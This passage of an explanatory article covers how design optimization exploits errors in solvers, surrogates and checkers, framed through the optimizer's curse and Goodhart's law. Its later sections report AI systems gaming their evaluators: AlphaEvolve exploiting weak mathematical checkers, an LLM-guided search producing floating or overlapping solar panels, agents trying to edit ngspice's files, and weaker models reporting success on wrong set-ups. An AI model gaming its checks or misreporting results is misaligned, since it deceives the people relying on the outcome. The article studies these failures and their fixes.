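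The leak depends on the size of the channel. For slow flow between two flat walls a distance h apart, with viscosity μ and the same pressure drop along the channel and the solid beside it,

speed in the solid / average speed in the channel = 12μ / (αh²)

If α is 1,200μ/h², fluid moves through the solid at 1% of the speed in the channel, so a solid region 20 times as wide as the channel would carry 20% as much fluid. Halving the channel's width without changing α would raise the relative speed from 1% to 4%. A search for low flow resistance could therefore produce designs that rely on routes a real wall would block.

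Raising α reduces the leak but makes the search harder. If the limit is 120,000μ/h² and resistance is proportional to the amount of solid, an element that is only 1% solid slows the flow as much as a fully solid one did under the earlier limit. *On the Calculation of the Brinkman Penalization Term in Density-Based Topology Optimization* (2023) notes that a proportional rule penalizes partly solid elements severely. Programs therefore include an extra parameter that changes how resistance rises between fluid and solid.

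Checking that no fluid disappears would not detect the leak, because fluid that seeps through a wall still comes out the other side. The engineer has to repeat the calculation with walls that fluid can't enter.

### Empty space that vibrates

In vibration problems, nearly empty elements can give a good design a bad score. Engineers often want a structure's lowest natural frequency to be high, so that an engine or the wind doesn't set it shaking. The frequency depends on the square root of stiffness divided by mass. Under the usual penalized law, an element with a density of 0.1 has 0.001 of the solid's stiffness. If it keeps 0.1 of the mass, its frequency scale is

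√(0.001 / 0.1) = 0.1

times that of the solid. At a density of 0.01 the figure falls to 0.01. The solver may therefore report a slow vibration in the space between the bars, where the real structure contains only air.

Similar false results occur in calculations of buckling, the sudden sideways bending of a compressed part. *Finite Strain Topology Optimization with Nonlinear Stability Constraints* (2023) shows that surrounding an ordinary column with almost empty elements adds extra ways of buckling to the results, although the column is the same. According to *Towards solving large scale topology optimization problems with buckling constraints* (2019), the cause is a poor match between the formulas for stiffness and stress as density approaches zero.

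Making the empty material even weaker doesn't necessarily remove the false vibrations. *Maximization of Neumann eigenvalues* (2022) reports that they persisted after this change, and that a different formulation avoided them. Another option is to identify the false vibrations and ignore them. *Revisiting element removal for density-based structural topology optimization with reintroduction* (2020) treats a vibration as false if more than half of its strain energy lies in elements with a density below 0.1.

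*Dissipation Dilution-Driven Topology Optimization for Maximizing the Q Factor of Nanomechanical Resonators* (2024) describes sudden drops in the score when compressed empty regions produced false vibrations. The robust method follows the worst score among several copies of the design, so the program used steps to correct a vibration that did not exist and could end up with a poor design. An optimizer set to lower the frequency might exploit the same error.

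### Thin bars that break the rules

Stress limits can also keep an optimizer from finding good designs, even when the solver calculates the stress correctly. For example, if a much stiffer frame stretches a steel bar by 0.1%, the stress in the bar is 200 newtons per square millimetre whatever its thickness, because stress depends on how far the material stretches. If the limit is 150, a bar of any thickness exceeds it, but a design without the bar is allowed because there is nothing to overstress.

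An optimizer that removes material gradually can't reach that design, because every step on the way is forbidden. The usual remedy is to relax the limit for partly dense material. Pedrini and colleagues use

relaxed stress = √ρ × stress

For the bar in this example, the relaxed stress falls below 150 once the density drops below 0.56, so the program can keep thinning the bar until it disappears. The formula doesn't change the stress at full density, but it understates the stress in grey material, so the finished design should contain very little of it.

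Pedrini and colleagues applied this to an L-shaped bracket, whose inner corner concentrates stress. They limited the peak stress to 70% of its value in a bracket optimized only for stiffness. The program met the limit by rounding the corner, which increased compliance by 3.6% on the finer grid. On the coarser grid, the increase was 12% in the main run. Changing the solver's settings or precision there led the search to different designs, with increases of 24% to 26%.

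### Checking the finished design

Corrections built into an optimizer work only against errors someone anticipated. A more general safeguard is to keep the finished design unchanged and analyse it again in a different way, most simply with a finer mesh. *Model-Informed Joint Material-Structural Optimization of Hard-Magnetic Soft Materials* (2026) compared meshes this way for a wheel and found that the coarsest mesh's result differed from the finest mesh's by 15.4%, while the result from the mesh chosen for the work differed by 0.8%.

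As with checkerboards, the design has to stay fixed during this check. The comparison also needs a definite standard for how much the score may change. *Implicit-adjoint finite-volume topology optimization of two-dimensional conjugate heat transfer* (2026) tested a fixed heat-conducting design on grids of 16 × 16, 24 × 24 and 32 × 32 elements and describes the change in score as smooth. But the score went from −0.0347 to −0.0412, a 19% change, so a finer grid might have changed it further.

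Body-fitted meshes provide a stronger test. The engineer draws a surface around the solid material, then builds new elements that follow it. Two squares that met at a corner now have either a gap or a neck of a certain width between them, and the solver calculates the effect. *MechFoundry* (2026), a system that automatically sets up and analyses everyday objects, compares its results with body-fitted meshes and flags differences above 10%. It can't make the comparison for some objects because their surfaces intersect themselves.

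Checking a design with a second program is less informative if both programs make the same assumptions. Pedrini and colleagues checked ten optimized designs in the commercial program Ansys. When both programs used the same type of element, the calculated movements agreed to within about four parts in ten billion. This is good evidence against programming mistakes, but both programs would give the same wrong answer for a checkerboard or a point hinge. When each used its own standard type of element, compliance differed by up to 1% and peak stress by up to 4.6%.

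Finer grids can even introduce errors. Pedrini and colleagues ran their program on a consumer graphics card, which is fastest when it stores numbers with about seven significant digits. Moving a whole element without deforming it should produce no force, but rounding made the program calculate a small one. The error grew on larger grids, reaching 5.4% of the compliance in one case. They then calculated with the differences between the movements of neighbouring nodes, which are exactly zero when the whole element shifts. This cut the largest error to about 0.001% without slowing the program.

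Researchers also disagree about what makes a fair test of an optimization method. *On the usefulness of non-gradient approaches in topology optimization* criticizes papers that use genetic algorithms and similar methods on extremely coarse grids, where they still need far more simulations than gradient methods need on fine grids. Coarse examples may also hide weaknesses. In Pedrini and colleagues' work, the ordinary force inverter lost only a quarter of its movement on the coarser grid but almost all of it on the finer one.

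They had set their hypotheses before the runs. One was that thinning would reduce the ordinary inverter's movement by more than half, and they reported that the results on the coarse grid did not confirm it. They also disclosed that the published runs were a second attempt, made after they had corrected the rounding error and seen the first results. Shared test systems could make such comparisons easier. Rinner (2025) describes SGLDBench, a system from the Technical University of Munich that lets researchers and companies compare methods for designing lightweight structures and can simulate more than 100 million elements on a desktop computer.

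## Do learned models and AI design systems have the same weakness?

Finer meshes and better elements expose many solver errors, but they often make simulations too slow for a search that needs thousands of scores. Many engineers therefore use a surrogate model, a fast approximation usually learned from data. They run the solver on a limited number of designs, fit the surrogate to the results and let the optimizer work with it. Surrogates have the same weakness as solvers, usually to a greater degree. AI systems that write their own designs have also exploited the programs that score those designs.

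### A straight line through three points

A solver applies the same equations to every design, so its errors tend to occur in particular situations, such as squares that meet at a corner or wires that nearly touch. A learned surrogate is fitted only to its training examples, so its predictions may be wrong for designs very different from those examples.

Suppose the stress in a part depends on its thickness x as x + 1/x, so that very thin and very thick parts both do badly. An engineer runs the solver at thicknesses of 2, 3 and 4 and fits a straight line to the results:

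predicted stress = 0.736 + 0.875x

| Thickness | Predicted stress | True stress |
|---|---|---|
| 3.5 | 3.80 | 3.79 |
| 2.5 | 2.92 | 2.90 |
| 1.5 | 2.05 | 2.17 |
| 1.0 | 1.61 | 2.00 |
| 0.2 | 0.91 | 5.20 |

The line is accurate to within 1% between the training points, so it would do very well in a test on new designs from that range. But if the permitted thicknesses run from 0.2 to 4, a search for the lowest predicted stress selects 0.2 instead of the best thickness, which is 1. At 0.2, the true stress is almost six times the prediction.

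*Offline Model-Based Optimization* (Kim, 2025), a review of such methods, calls this "objective hacking". *HFORD* (2026) describes it in the design of tiny inductors for millimetre-wave chips. Even when the surrogate predicts unseen test designs well, it can predict that an optimized design meets its target when the electromagnetic solver shows that it doesn't. In one example, the predicted curve had the right shape, but its peak had shifted too far.

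### A power module checked with the full solver

Yeh (2026), in *Simplified Swarm Optimization for Surrogate-Assisted Reliability Design*, measured how large the error can be. The product was a power module of the kind used in electric vehicles, whose chips are soldered to a ceramic plate with copper on both sides. The materials shrink by different amounts as the module cools, which bends it and stresses the ceramic. The optimizer could choose the three layer thicknesses and one of four ceramics.

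A finite element simulation of one design took about 2.9 hours, and a surrogate prediction took milliseconds. Yeh simulated 60 designs, trained the surrogates on 48 of them and kept 12 for testing. He then searched for designs with little bending, low ceramic stress and low solder strain, and ran the full simulation on some of the results. The table covers the design that one of the optimizers chose for the lowest ceramic stress. The surrogate figures are calculated from the percentage errors he reports.

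| Design | Surrogate | Finite element simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Best of the original 60 | – | 10.55 MPa |
| Optimized, first round | about 9.6 MPa | 12.99 MPa |
| Optimized, after adding 13 checked designs to the training data | about 11.7 MPa | 13.01 MPa |
| Optimized, after adding 8 more | about 11.6 MPa | 12.89 MPa |

The first surrogate predicted that the optimized design would have 9% less ceramic stress than the best of the 60 original designs, but the simulation gave 23% more. An engineer who cared only about ceramic stress would have done better to use that original design.

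Most of the optimized designs had at least one thickness within 1% of its permitted minimum or maximum, where training examples were scarce. The stress surrogate's poor performance on the 12 test designs had also been a warning. It scored only about 0.31 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always guessing the average, although it had scored 0.81 on the usual check, which repeatedly holds back part of the training data for testing.

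The surrogate for bending scored 0.99 on the test designs, and its predictions were within 1.1% of the simulation. According to the solver, one optimized design bent 4.8% less than the best of the 60.

A surrogate also inherits the errors of the solver that produced its examples. When Yeh repeated four simulations on a finer mesh, the bending hardly changed, but the ceramic stress changed by −16% to +15%. Some of the surrogate's remaining error of about 10% may therefore come from the solver. Yeh did not build any of the optimized modules.

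Designs optimized with a learned model can perform about as well as the model predicts. *CANTO* (2026) used a surrogate to find shapes with low drag and at least a given volume. For one of them, the surrogate predicted a drag coefficient of 0.1566 and the flow solver calculated 0.1586. The best suitable shape in the training data had a coefficient of 0.1867. None of the predictions was off by more than 2.2%.

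How well the training data covers the possible designs may explain much of the difference. *Physics-Informed Uncertainty Enables Reliable AI-driven Design* (2026) compared searches that used only a surrogate with searches that used the full solver. The surrogate-only searches did much worse on designs that had to block a band of frequencies, but about as well on designs that had to let a band through. This may be because designs that let a band through were more common among the possible designs, and so in the training data.

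### Ways to limit the damage

The simplest defence keeps the search near the training data. *Physics-Structured Surrogate Modeling and Conformal Robust Multipoint Optimization for Glider Wing Design* (2025) measures how far each wing is from its 20 nearest neighbours in the data and forbids any wing beyond a set distance. In the thickness example, a limit of 0.5 from the nearest training point stops the search at 1.5. The true stress there is 2.17, which is better than at any training point, but the limit also excludes the best thickness. A penalty that grows with distance is more flexible, but in this example the search would still go to 0.2 if the penalty were below 0.875 per unit of distance.

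Another defence trains the surrogate to give unfamiliar designs lower scores. The best-known version is *Conservative Objective Models*, which Trabucco and colleagues published in 2021. As described in *Incorporating Surrogate Gradient Norm to Improve Offline Optimization Techniques* (2025), the method runs an optimizer for a few steps on an ordinary surrogate, treats the designs it reaches as unfamiliar, and trains the surrogate to lower its optimistic scores for them. The 2025 paper argues that this way of identifying unfamiliar designs depends on one particular surrogate or search, so the method may miss other weak spots.

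Ensembles use disagreement as a warning. The engineer trains several surrogates and, when lower scores are better, ranks designs by

cautious score = average prediction + k × spread of the predictions

where k sets the degree of caution. This fails if all the surrogates make the same mistake. Fitting a line to each pair of points in the thickness example gives three surrogates, which predict stresses of 0.77, 0.93 and 1.00 at a thickness of 0.2. They agree fairly well, and all are far below the true 5.20.

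Felten, Apaza and colleagues (2025), in *EngiBench*, found that ensembles were not enough for a power converter with 18 components. Their surrogates predicted its voltage gain and its ripple, an unwanted variation in the output. In all ten runs, the surrogates' predictions for the designs they rated as the best trade-offs differed sharply from the values the circuit simulator ngspice calculated. Felten and colleagues mainly blame the ripple, whose extreme values the surrogates could not learn well.

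The most dependable defence is to run the solver during the search and retrain the surrogate on the results, as Yeh did, which adds training examples in the regions the optimizer has been searching. *A Blueprint for Self-Evolving Coding Agents in Vehicle Aerodynamic Drag Prediction* (2026) recommends using the surrogate to rank large batches of car shapes, then running the flow solver on the few best and on those with uncertain predictions. The final decision rests on the solver's results. In Yeh's work, adding 13 checked designs to the training data cut the stress error for the best compromise designs from about 15% to about 2%. For the lowest-stress designs, the error fell from about 26% to about 10%, and a further round hardly improved it.

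According to *Rethinking Learnability in Offline Data-driven Optimization* (2026), some newer methods train the surrogate to rank designs instead of predicting their exact scores. Others replace the surrogate with a generative model trained to produce designs for a requested score. Generated designs also need checking. When Felten and colleagues generated aircraft wing sections with three such models, the flow solver could not process 1.4% to 30% of them, depending on the model.

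### Weak checkers in mathematics

Language models can now propose designs. AlphaEvolve, from Google DeepMind, is an evolutionary algorithm in which a language model supplies the mutations by rewriting computer programs, and a checker written by the user scores their output. In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues applied it to 67 mathematical problems and improved on several of the best known results. They also report a "cheating phenomenon", in which the system exploited weaknesses in the checker.

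AlphaEvolve exploited its checker in the first problem the researchers tried. The task was to find a function whose overlap with a shifted copy of itself stays large, relative to the square of the area under the function, for every shift from 0 to 1. Mathematicians had already proved that the best possible score lies between 0.37 and 0.411. The checker estimated areas by numerical integration, which uses the function's values at a limited number of points. AlphaEvolve always ended up with highly irregular functions for which this method gave impossibly high scores.

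Such an error can arise, for example, when a function equals 1 at every sampled point and 0 almost everywhere else. Its true area is close to zero, but the checker would compute the same area as for a function that equals 1 everywhere. The Bell Labs oscillators similarly passed their test because the instrument took readings too rarely. Georgiev and colleagues did not repeat the experiment, but they say they would now allow only step functions with steps of a fixed width, a restriction that had worked on related problems.

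A second case involved finding how few triangles a graph can contain if it has a given share of all possible lines. A graph is a set of points with lines joining some of the pairs. AlphaEvolve had to supply 100 graphs. The checker plotted each graph's share of triangles against its share of lines, connected the plotted points with straight segments and measured the area underneath, where smaller was better.

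The mistake was to assume that the segments never pass below the true minimum. The minimum is known exactly, and its curve bulges upwards between certain points. A graph with half of all possible lines need not contain any triangles, and one with two thirds of the lines can have as few as 22.2% of the possible triangles. Halfway between these two points, the segment is at 11.1%, but the true minimum is 11.9%. AlphaEvolve placed its points so that the segments cut off as much of the bulges as possible, although nobody had told it what problem it was solving.

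Georgiev and colleagues noticed the error because the area was smaller than the proven minimum. On an unsolved problem, they would have had no proven minimum to compare it with. They replaced the segments with a bound that always holds. Adding lines to a graph can't lower the minimum share of triangles, and raises it by at most three times the added share of lines. With this bound, the two graphs in the example show only that the minimum halfway between them is at most 22.2%. The bound is loose, but it can't fall below the true minimum, and adding more graphs tightens it. With this checker, AlphaEvolve converged on the correct curve.

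Georgiev and colleagues took precautions in advance for other problems. One task was to arrange seven endless cylinders of equal width so that each touches all the others. Rounding errors could have let through an arrangement of nearly parallel cylinders that touched extremely far away, so the checker required every contact to lie within a cube 100 units wide. Another task was to find the largest solid object that can pass through a corridor with two turns. Standard geometry software accumulated errors over thousands of small movements, so they wrote a stricter calculation that guaranteed a volume of at least 1.81. This was below their estimate of 1.84 but above the 1.77 they had estimated for the best earlier candidate.

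Strict checkers are often slow. For one problem, the group compared a fast checker that used rounded numbers with a slower one that used exact fractions. For another, they tested candidates at fewer points during the search than when they checked the finished ones.

### Solar panels in mid-air

The clearest engineering case comes from Google. Brenner, Dorfman and Platt (2026), in *Optimized Three-Dimensional Photovoltaic Structures with LLM guided Tree Search*, used an AI system to arrange solar panels above a flat roof in Boston to collect as much energy as possible on 21 June. A language model repeatedly rewrote a program that generated the panels' positions. A simulator then traced rays from the panels towards the sun at six-minute intervals through the day to find which panels were in shadow.

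The first search found designs about four times as productive as a flat panel, but some of their panels hung unsupported in the air. The problem was mainly a missing requirement, like the missing limit on the thickness of the evolved lens. A coding agent examining the results with a human expert identified the problem and proposed a new check. The check starts from the panels that touch the ground and moves from panel to panel through shared corners. The design loses points if any panel can't be reached this way.

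The next search exploited an error in the simulator by producing slivers less than a millimetre across and stacks of overlapping panels. The ray tracer missed such tiny gaps and surfaces, so light passed through solid panels and several panels collected the same light. Some designs also avoided shadows by extending outside the permitted space. Brenner and colleagues added penalties for overlapping panels and enforced the boundaries. A more general safeguard would be to compare the energy collected with the sunlight entering the space, which would expose double counting whatever shape caused it.

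After these changes, the best design collected 2.3 times as much energy as a flat panel. It beat a human-designed open cube from 2012 with the same panel area by only 2.9%. These figures also come from the simulator, and Brenner and colleagues do not report building the design.

Detailed accounts like this one seem to be scarce in engineering. In the closest parallel, circuit-design agents tried to change the temperature coefficients in ngspice's files. The small number of reports is only weak evidence that such exploits are rare, because a team that finds one may fix the checker and publish the final design.

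AI agents can also get a false result without exploiting a loophole, if they don't notice that a simulation is wrong. *AI agents can redesign engineering parts* (2026) describes an agent that changed about 1,650 values in the computer model of a magnesium stent, a small tube that holds a blood vessel open. Using at most 15 simulations, the agent reduced a measure of strain by a third, which is about ten times the variation caused by rebuilding the model. A person still had to set up the simulation, because weaker language models accepted incorrect set-ups and reported success.

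## Why does optimization seek out the errors in its model?

Loopholes have turned up in circuits, antennas, beams and mathematical checkers, under search methods as different as random mutation and gradient steps. The common cause is that a design's score reflects both its quality and any errors in the test, so choosing the highest score also favors designs whose scores are inflated by those errors.

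### The best of 1,000 designs

Each design's score has two parts:

score = true value + error

Suppose a test's errors average zero and are unrelated to the designs' true values. A design picked at random is then scored correctly on average, but the top scorer is usually overrated. Smith and Winkler (2006) called the resulting disappointment the optimizer's curse.

Now suppose a search tries 1,000 designs whose true values follow a normal distribution, or bell curve, with an average of 0 and a spread (standard deviation) of 1. The errors follow another normal distribution with an average of 0 and a spread of σ. The scores then have a spread of √(1 + σ²). The highest of 1,000 draws from a normal distribution lies on average 3.24 spreads above the middle, so

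average winning score = 3.24 × √(1 + σ²)

share of it that is true value = 1 / (1 + σ²)

| Error spread σ | Winning score | Winner's true value | Share of the score that is error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3.26 | 3.23 | 1% |
| 1 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 50% |
| 3 | 10.25 | 1.03 | 90% |

The best of the 1,000 designs has a true value of 3.24 on average. With an error spread of 1, the search therefore picks a design with about 70% of that value, which is still much better than a random design. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a statistics blog post, makes the same point that the curse is an over-optimistic estimate, not a bad choice.

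*The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) derives a more general formula and connects it with the breeder's equation. A farmer who breeds from the heaviest animals selects for both good genes and good feeding, but the offspring inherit only the genes.

The curse is weaker when one option is clearly better than the rest. *Correction to “The Optimizer’s Curse”* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) gives figures for a choice between three options with an error spread of 1. If all three are equally good, the chosen option falls short of its estimate by 0.85 on average. As the separation between their true values increases to 3, the shortfall drops to 0.07 and the chance of choosing the best option rises from 33% to 98%.

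An engineer who knows the spreads can correct for the curse by multiplying each score by the share of it expected to be true value. *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* quotes Smith and Winkler's general version of this correction, which uses Bayes' rule to combine each estimate with prior knowledge. The correction can change which design the engineer chooses if some scores are more reliable than others. A score of 4.6 from a rough solver with an error spread of 1 suggests a true value of 2.3, while a score of 3.0 from an accurate solver with an error spread of 0.1 suggests 2.97.

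### Rare errors that are very large

If errors are normally distributed, one that is three standard deviations above average occurs about once in 740 designs, and one that is six above occurs about once in a billion. Large solver errors can be much more common. In the earlier example of two nearly touching wires, the calculated current was about 5 divided by the gap between two coefficients, so a small mistake in a coefficient changes the current in proportion to 1/gap². If all small gaps are equally common, errors 100 times as large are only a tenth as common.

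Suppose a solver scores 999 designs in 1,000 with perfect accuracy and wildly overrates the other one, and that these errors differ so much in size that the most overrated design tested always gets the highest score. The search then picks the best design it has tested if none of them is overrated, and otherwise picks one that is no better on average than a random design.

| Designs tried | Winner's true value, normal errors with a spread of 1 | Winner's true value, one design in 1,000 wildly overrated |
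|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.09 | 1.52 |
| 100 | 1.77 | 2.27 |
| 1,000 | 2.29 | 1.19 |
| 10,000 | 2.72 | 0.00 |

With normal errors, a stronger search keeps finding better designs, although they fall further short of their predicted performance. With rare, large errors, a stronger search improves the designs at first, but searching harder still erases those gains. This is why the solver in the last column is the better choice for searching 100 designs but is useless for 10,000.

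*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024), a study of how language models learn from imperfect ratings, proves general versions of both results, assuming that errors and true values are independent. If very large errors are sufficiently more common than very large true values, demanding ever higher scores eventually yields designs no better than average. If large errors become rare fast enough, as in a normal distribution, and true values have no upper limit, the true value of the selected designs keeps rising. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) finds the same rise and fall for true values between 0 and 1 with rare, large errors.

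The most extreme engineering cases, such as the beam with QR-like fragments and Pitzer's Yagi antenna, look like errors of this kind.

### Errors that a search can climb

So far the designs have been random draws, but evolutionary algorithms and gradient methods improve a design step by step. For each step,

change in score = change in true value + change in error

If a mutation lowers the true value by 1 and raises the error by 2, the score rises by 1, so the search keeps the mutation.

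Suppose 20 of the bits in a design each raise the score by 1 and lower the true value by 1 when set to 1. Only about one random string in a million (2²⁰) has all 20 set, but a search that starts with none of them set and keeps every improvement gets there in 20 successful flips. The score rises by 20 while the true value falls by 20. Checkerboard patterns in topology optimization grow in the same way, because even a slight alternation of densities raises the calculated stiffness. If the error appeared only when all 20 bits were set together, no sequence of rising scores would lead to it, and the search would probably miss it.

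In this example the error is largest where the true value is lowest. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, calculate the effect of such a connection. For normal distributions,

share of a high score that is true value = (a + c) / (a + b + 2c)

where a is the variance (the spread squared) of the true values, b is the variance of the errors, and c is their covariance, which is negative if worse designs tend to have larger errors. Take a spread of 1 for the true values and 2 for the errors, with a covariance of −1.5. The share is then

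(1 − 1.5) / (1 + 4 − 3) = −0.25

The best of 1,000 designs scores 4.58 on average, the same as in the first example, but its true value is −1.15. The engineer would have done better to pick a design at random, but could not tell this from the winning score.

Such a connection is plausible whenever the solver overestimates the benefit of a feature that also harms the real part. For example, where two squares in a mechanism meet only at a corner, the solver models the corner as a perfect hinge, but the real part would fail there.

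### When the test uses a real device

Intrinsic evolution has no solver to be wrong, so the error must come from elsewhere. Let f(x, c) be the real performance of design x under condition c, which covers the chip, the temperature, the supply voltage and everything else that matters. The experimenter tests under one condition, c₀, but the product has to work under all the operating conditions C. Its true value is therefore

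F(x) = average of f(x, c) over all c in C

If a solver calculates the score s(x, c₀), the total error splits into two parts:

s(x, c₀) − F(x) = [s(x, c₀) − f(x, c₀)] + [f(x, c₀) − F(x)]

The first bracket is the model error, the difference between calculated and real performance under the tested condition. The second is the condition gap, the difference between real performance in the test and real performance in use. With intrinsic evolution and a sound instrument, the model error is zero, so only the condition gap remains.

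For example, a circuit that scores 1.00 on the test chip and 0.20 on each of nine others averages 0.28, so its condition gap is 1.00 − 0.28 = 0.72. A better voltmeter would still read 1.00 on the test chip. The tone discriminator had such a gap because its measured performance was real but depended on the chip and the temperature. A simulated circuit can have one too, as JPL's faulty NAND gate did, because the search never tested it with slow signals.

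Selection treats the model error and the condition gap alike because the search receives only their sum. A finer mesh or a better transistor model reduces only the model error, while testing under more conditions in the same solver reduces only the condition gap.

An experimenter can also draw a new condition from C at random for every test. A design's average score over many tests is then F(x), so a circuit that suits only one chip soon loses its advantage. Thompson's scheme of running candidates and their descendants on different chips comes close to this. If every test uses one of the same few chips, though, part of the gap remains no matter how many tests are run.

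Sometimes a design changes the conditions it operates under. In a circuit built from copies of JPL's evolved AND gate, for example, each gate received a worse input than it had in the test. El-Mhamdi and Hoang make a similar point about software such as recommendation systems, that a test on fixed data misses how a system changes its users' behaviour and therefore the data it later receives.

### Types of Goodhart's law

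Economists and computer scientists call this problem Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern wrote the popular version: "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four types.

In **regressional** Goodhart, or the optimizer's curse, the measure equals the goal plus random noise, so selection favours candidates whose scores were raised by noise. The best of Thompson's first 50 random circuits owed its score to noise, and luck probably helped the iCE40 oscillator too. Measuring again corrects this kind of error, but rerunning a solver normally gives the same wrong figure.

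**Extremal** Goodhart occurs when selection leads to unusual designs for which the normal relationship between measure and goal breaks down. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares the difference between regressional and extremal Goodhart to that between interpolation and extrapolation. Most of the solver loopholes are extremal. Manheim and Garrabrant describe two ways it can happen:

- In *model insufficiency*, a simplified model is accurate enough for ordinary designs but not for the selected ones. Four-node elements, MININEC's treatment of the ground and Yeh's stress surrogate all fit this description.
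- In a *change of regime*, different rules apply beyond some boundary. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a wind gauge that reads too low in winds stronger than it was built for. The Bell Labs oscillators, which ran too fast for their instrument, are a close parallel.

The tone discriminator is also an example, though it fits less neatly. If a conventional clocked circuit works well on one chip, that is strong evidence that it will work well on another, but unconstrained evolution found circuits for which this was not true.

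**Causal** Goodhart occurs when an intervention breaks the link between the measure and the goal. The simplest form is changing the measure directly, as when a teacher alters students' grades. The AI agents that tried to edit the temperature coefficients in ngspice's files did much the same.

Manheim and Garrabrant classify an overlooked second cause under regressional or extremal Goodhart if the measure is used only for selection. Layzell's radio receivers therefore belong in one of those categories. Their frequency reading came from nearby computers instead of from an oscillation in the circuit, but the algorithm did not alter the laboratory's radio waves and only kept circuits that responded to them.

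**Adversarial** Goodhart requires another agent with its own goals. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) reserves the term for a system that actively manipulates the measure, and judges the language models it studied too weak to do so. An evolutionary algorithm has no goals, so none of the evolved circuits or antennas is an example. The ngspice agents come closest, because they could read about the test and act on its files. Whether that counts as adversarial depends on whether an agent trained to pass tests has a goal that differs from its user's.

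### Is it ordinary overfitting?

Overfitting occurs when a model fits accidents in its training data and then does worse on new data. A sceptic could say that evolved circuits overfit their test and need no separate theory. Overfitting and the exploitation of model errors are certainly related. *Optimizer's Information Criterion* (2023) notes the connection, and El-Mhamdi and Hoang treat overfitting as one instance of Goodhart's law.

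The sceptic is largely right about differences between chips. A circuit that works only on the chip where it evolved has overfitted to that chip, and a test on new chips reveals this. A larger test also helps, as it does with other kinds of overfitting. Hu and Tang had language models rewrite their own instructions and keep the versions that scored better on the same small set of questions. With 16 questions, the final score was 13 to 20 percentage points higher than accuracy on 600 unseen questions. With 256, the difference was 1 to 5 points.

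A solver error is different because more data from the same solver repeats it. Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026), in *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, give an example with unlimited data and no noise at all. The true outcome rises in a straight line from 0, peaks at a setting t₀, and falls back to 0 at a setting of 1. An analyst fits a straight line through the origin. If the peak has a height of 1 and lies at 0.99, the fitted line is

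predicted outcome = 0.995 × setting

According to the line, the best setting is 1, with a predicted outcome of 0.995, but the true outcome there is 0. If the analyst splits the data and fits a second line as a check, the two lines are identical, so the check misses the error. The analyst has to try a setting of 1 to find it.

### Would a better model solve it?

A better model nearly solves the problem if its errors are small for every design the search can reach. In the first table, reducing the error spread from 1 to 0.1 cut the error's share of the winning score from 50% to 1%. Linden's evolved Yagis, all variations on a familiar layout, came from a real search in which the errors were small throughout.

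A model can be accurate on average, which is how engineers usually judge it, and still be badly wrong about the design the search chooses. The straight line in Bastani and colleagues' example has a typical error of only about 6% of the peak. It is badly wrong only for settings close to 1, where its highest prediction lies. Bastani and colleagues also simulated assigning refugees to cities, using data in which no method could beat random assignment. A standard method based on a predictive model still produced estimated employment gains of about 60%.

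In a simulated recommendation system, El-Mhamdi and Hoang scored 100,000 versions of an algorithm with a model that was correct except for one number, which described how strongly past recommendations shape a user's preferences. The scores had a correlation of 0.8 with the true values, but the highest-scoring version had a true value of only 986, compared with 56,539 for the best version. They estimate that when errors follow a power law, in which very large errors are fairly common, safely selecting the top 1% of candidates could require a correlation of about 0.99995.

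Searches also tend to get larger as solvers become more accurate. Suppose engineers remove nine tenths of the flaws in the second table, so that the solver wildly overrates only one design in 10,000. The chance of finding an overrated design in a search through 1,000 falls from 63% to 10%. If faster computers then let the engineers try 10,000 designs, the chance returns to 63%. Even a perfect solver would leave the condition gap, because it would correctly calculate how the design performs in an incomplete test.

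### Do safety factors already cover it?

Engineers know their calculations are imprecise, so they build in a margin, for example by designing a beam for twice the load it should ever carry. A margin also protects optimized designs against small errors, which is why Lohn and colleagues aimed for extra gain in the ST5 antenna.

A margin based on ordinary designs is too small for selected ones. In the earlier example of 1,000 designs with an error spread of 1, suppose the engineer subtracts a margin of 2 from every score. A randomly chosen design's error exceeds this margin about 2% of the time, but the winner's error averages 2.29 and exceeds it about two times in three. To choose a suitable margin, the engineer has to know how many designs the search tried as well as how accurate the solver is.

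No practical safety margin can cover rare, large errors. A safety factor of 2 or even 10 doesn't help if the solver has overestimated the stiffness by a factor of almost three million, as it did for the beam with QR-like fragments. It also doesn't help if a circuit stops working altogether on another chip.

Where the engineer applies the margin also matters. If the engineer demands a higher score on the same test, the search continues until some design reaches it, and a loophole may be the easiest way to do so. Scoring thinned and thickened copies of a mechanism works better because it changes the test, so a fragile design scores poorly while the search can still find another.
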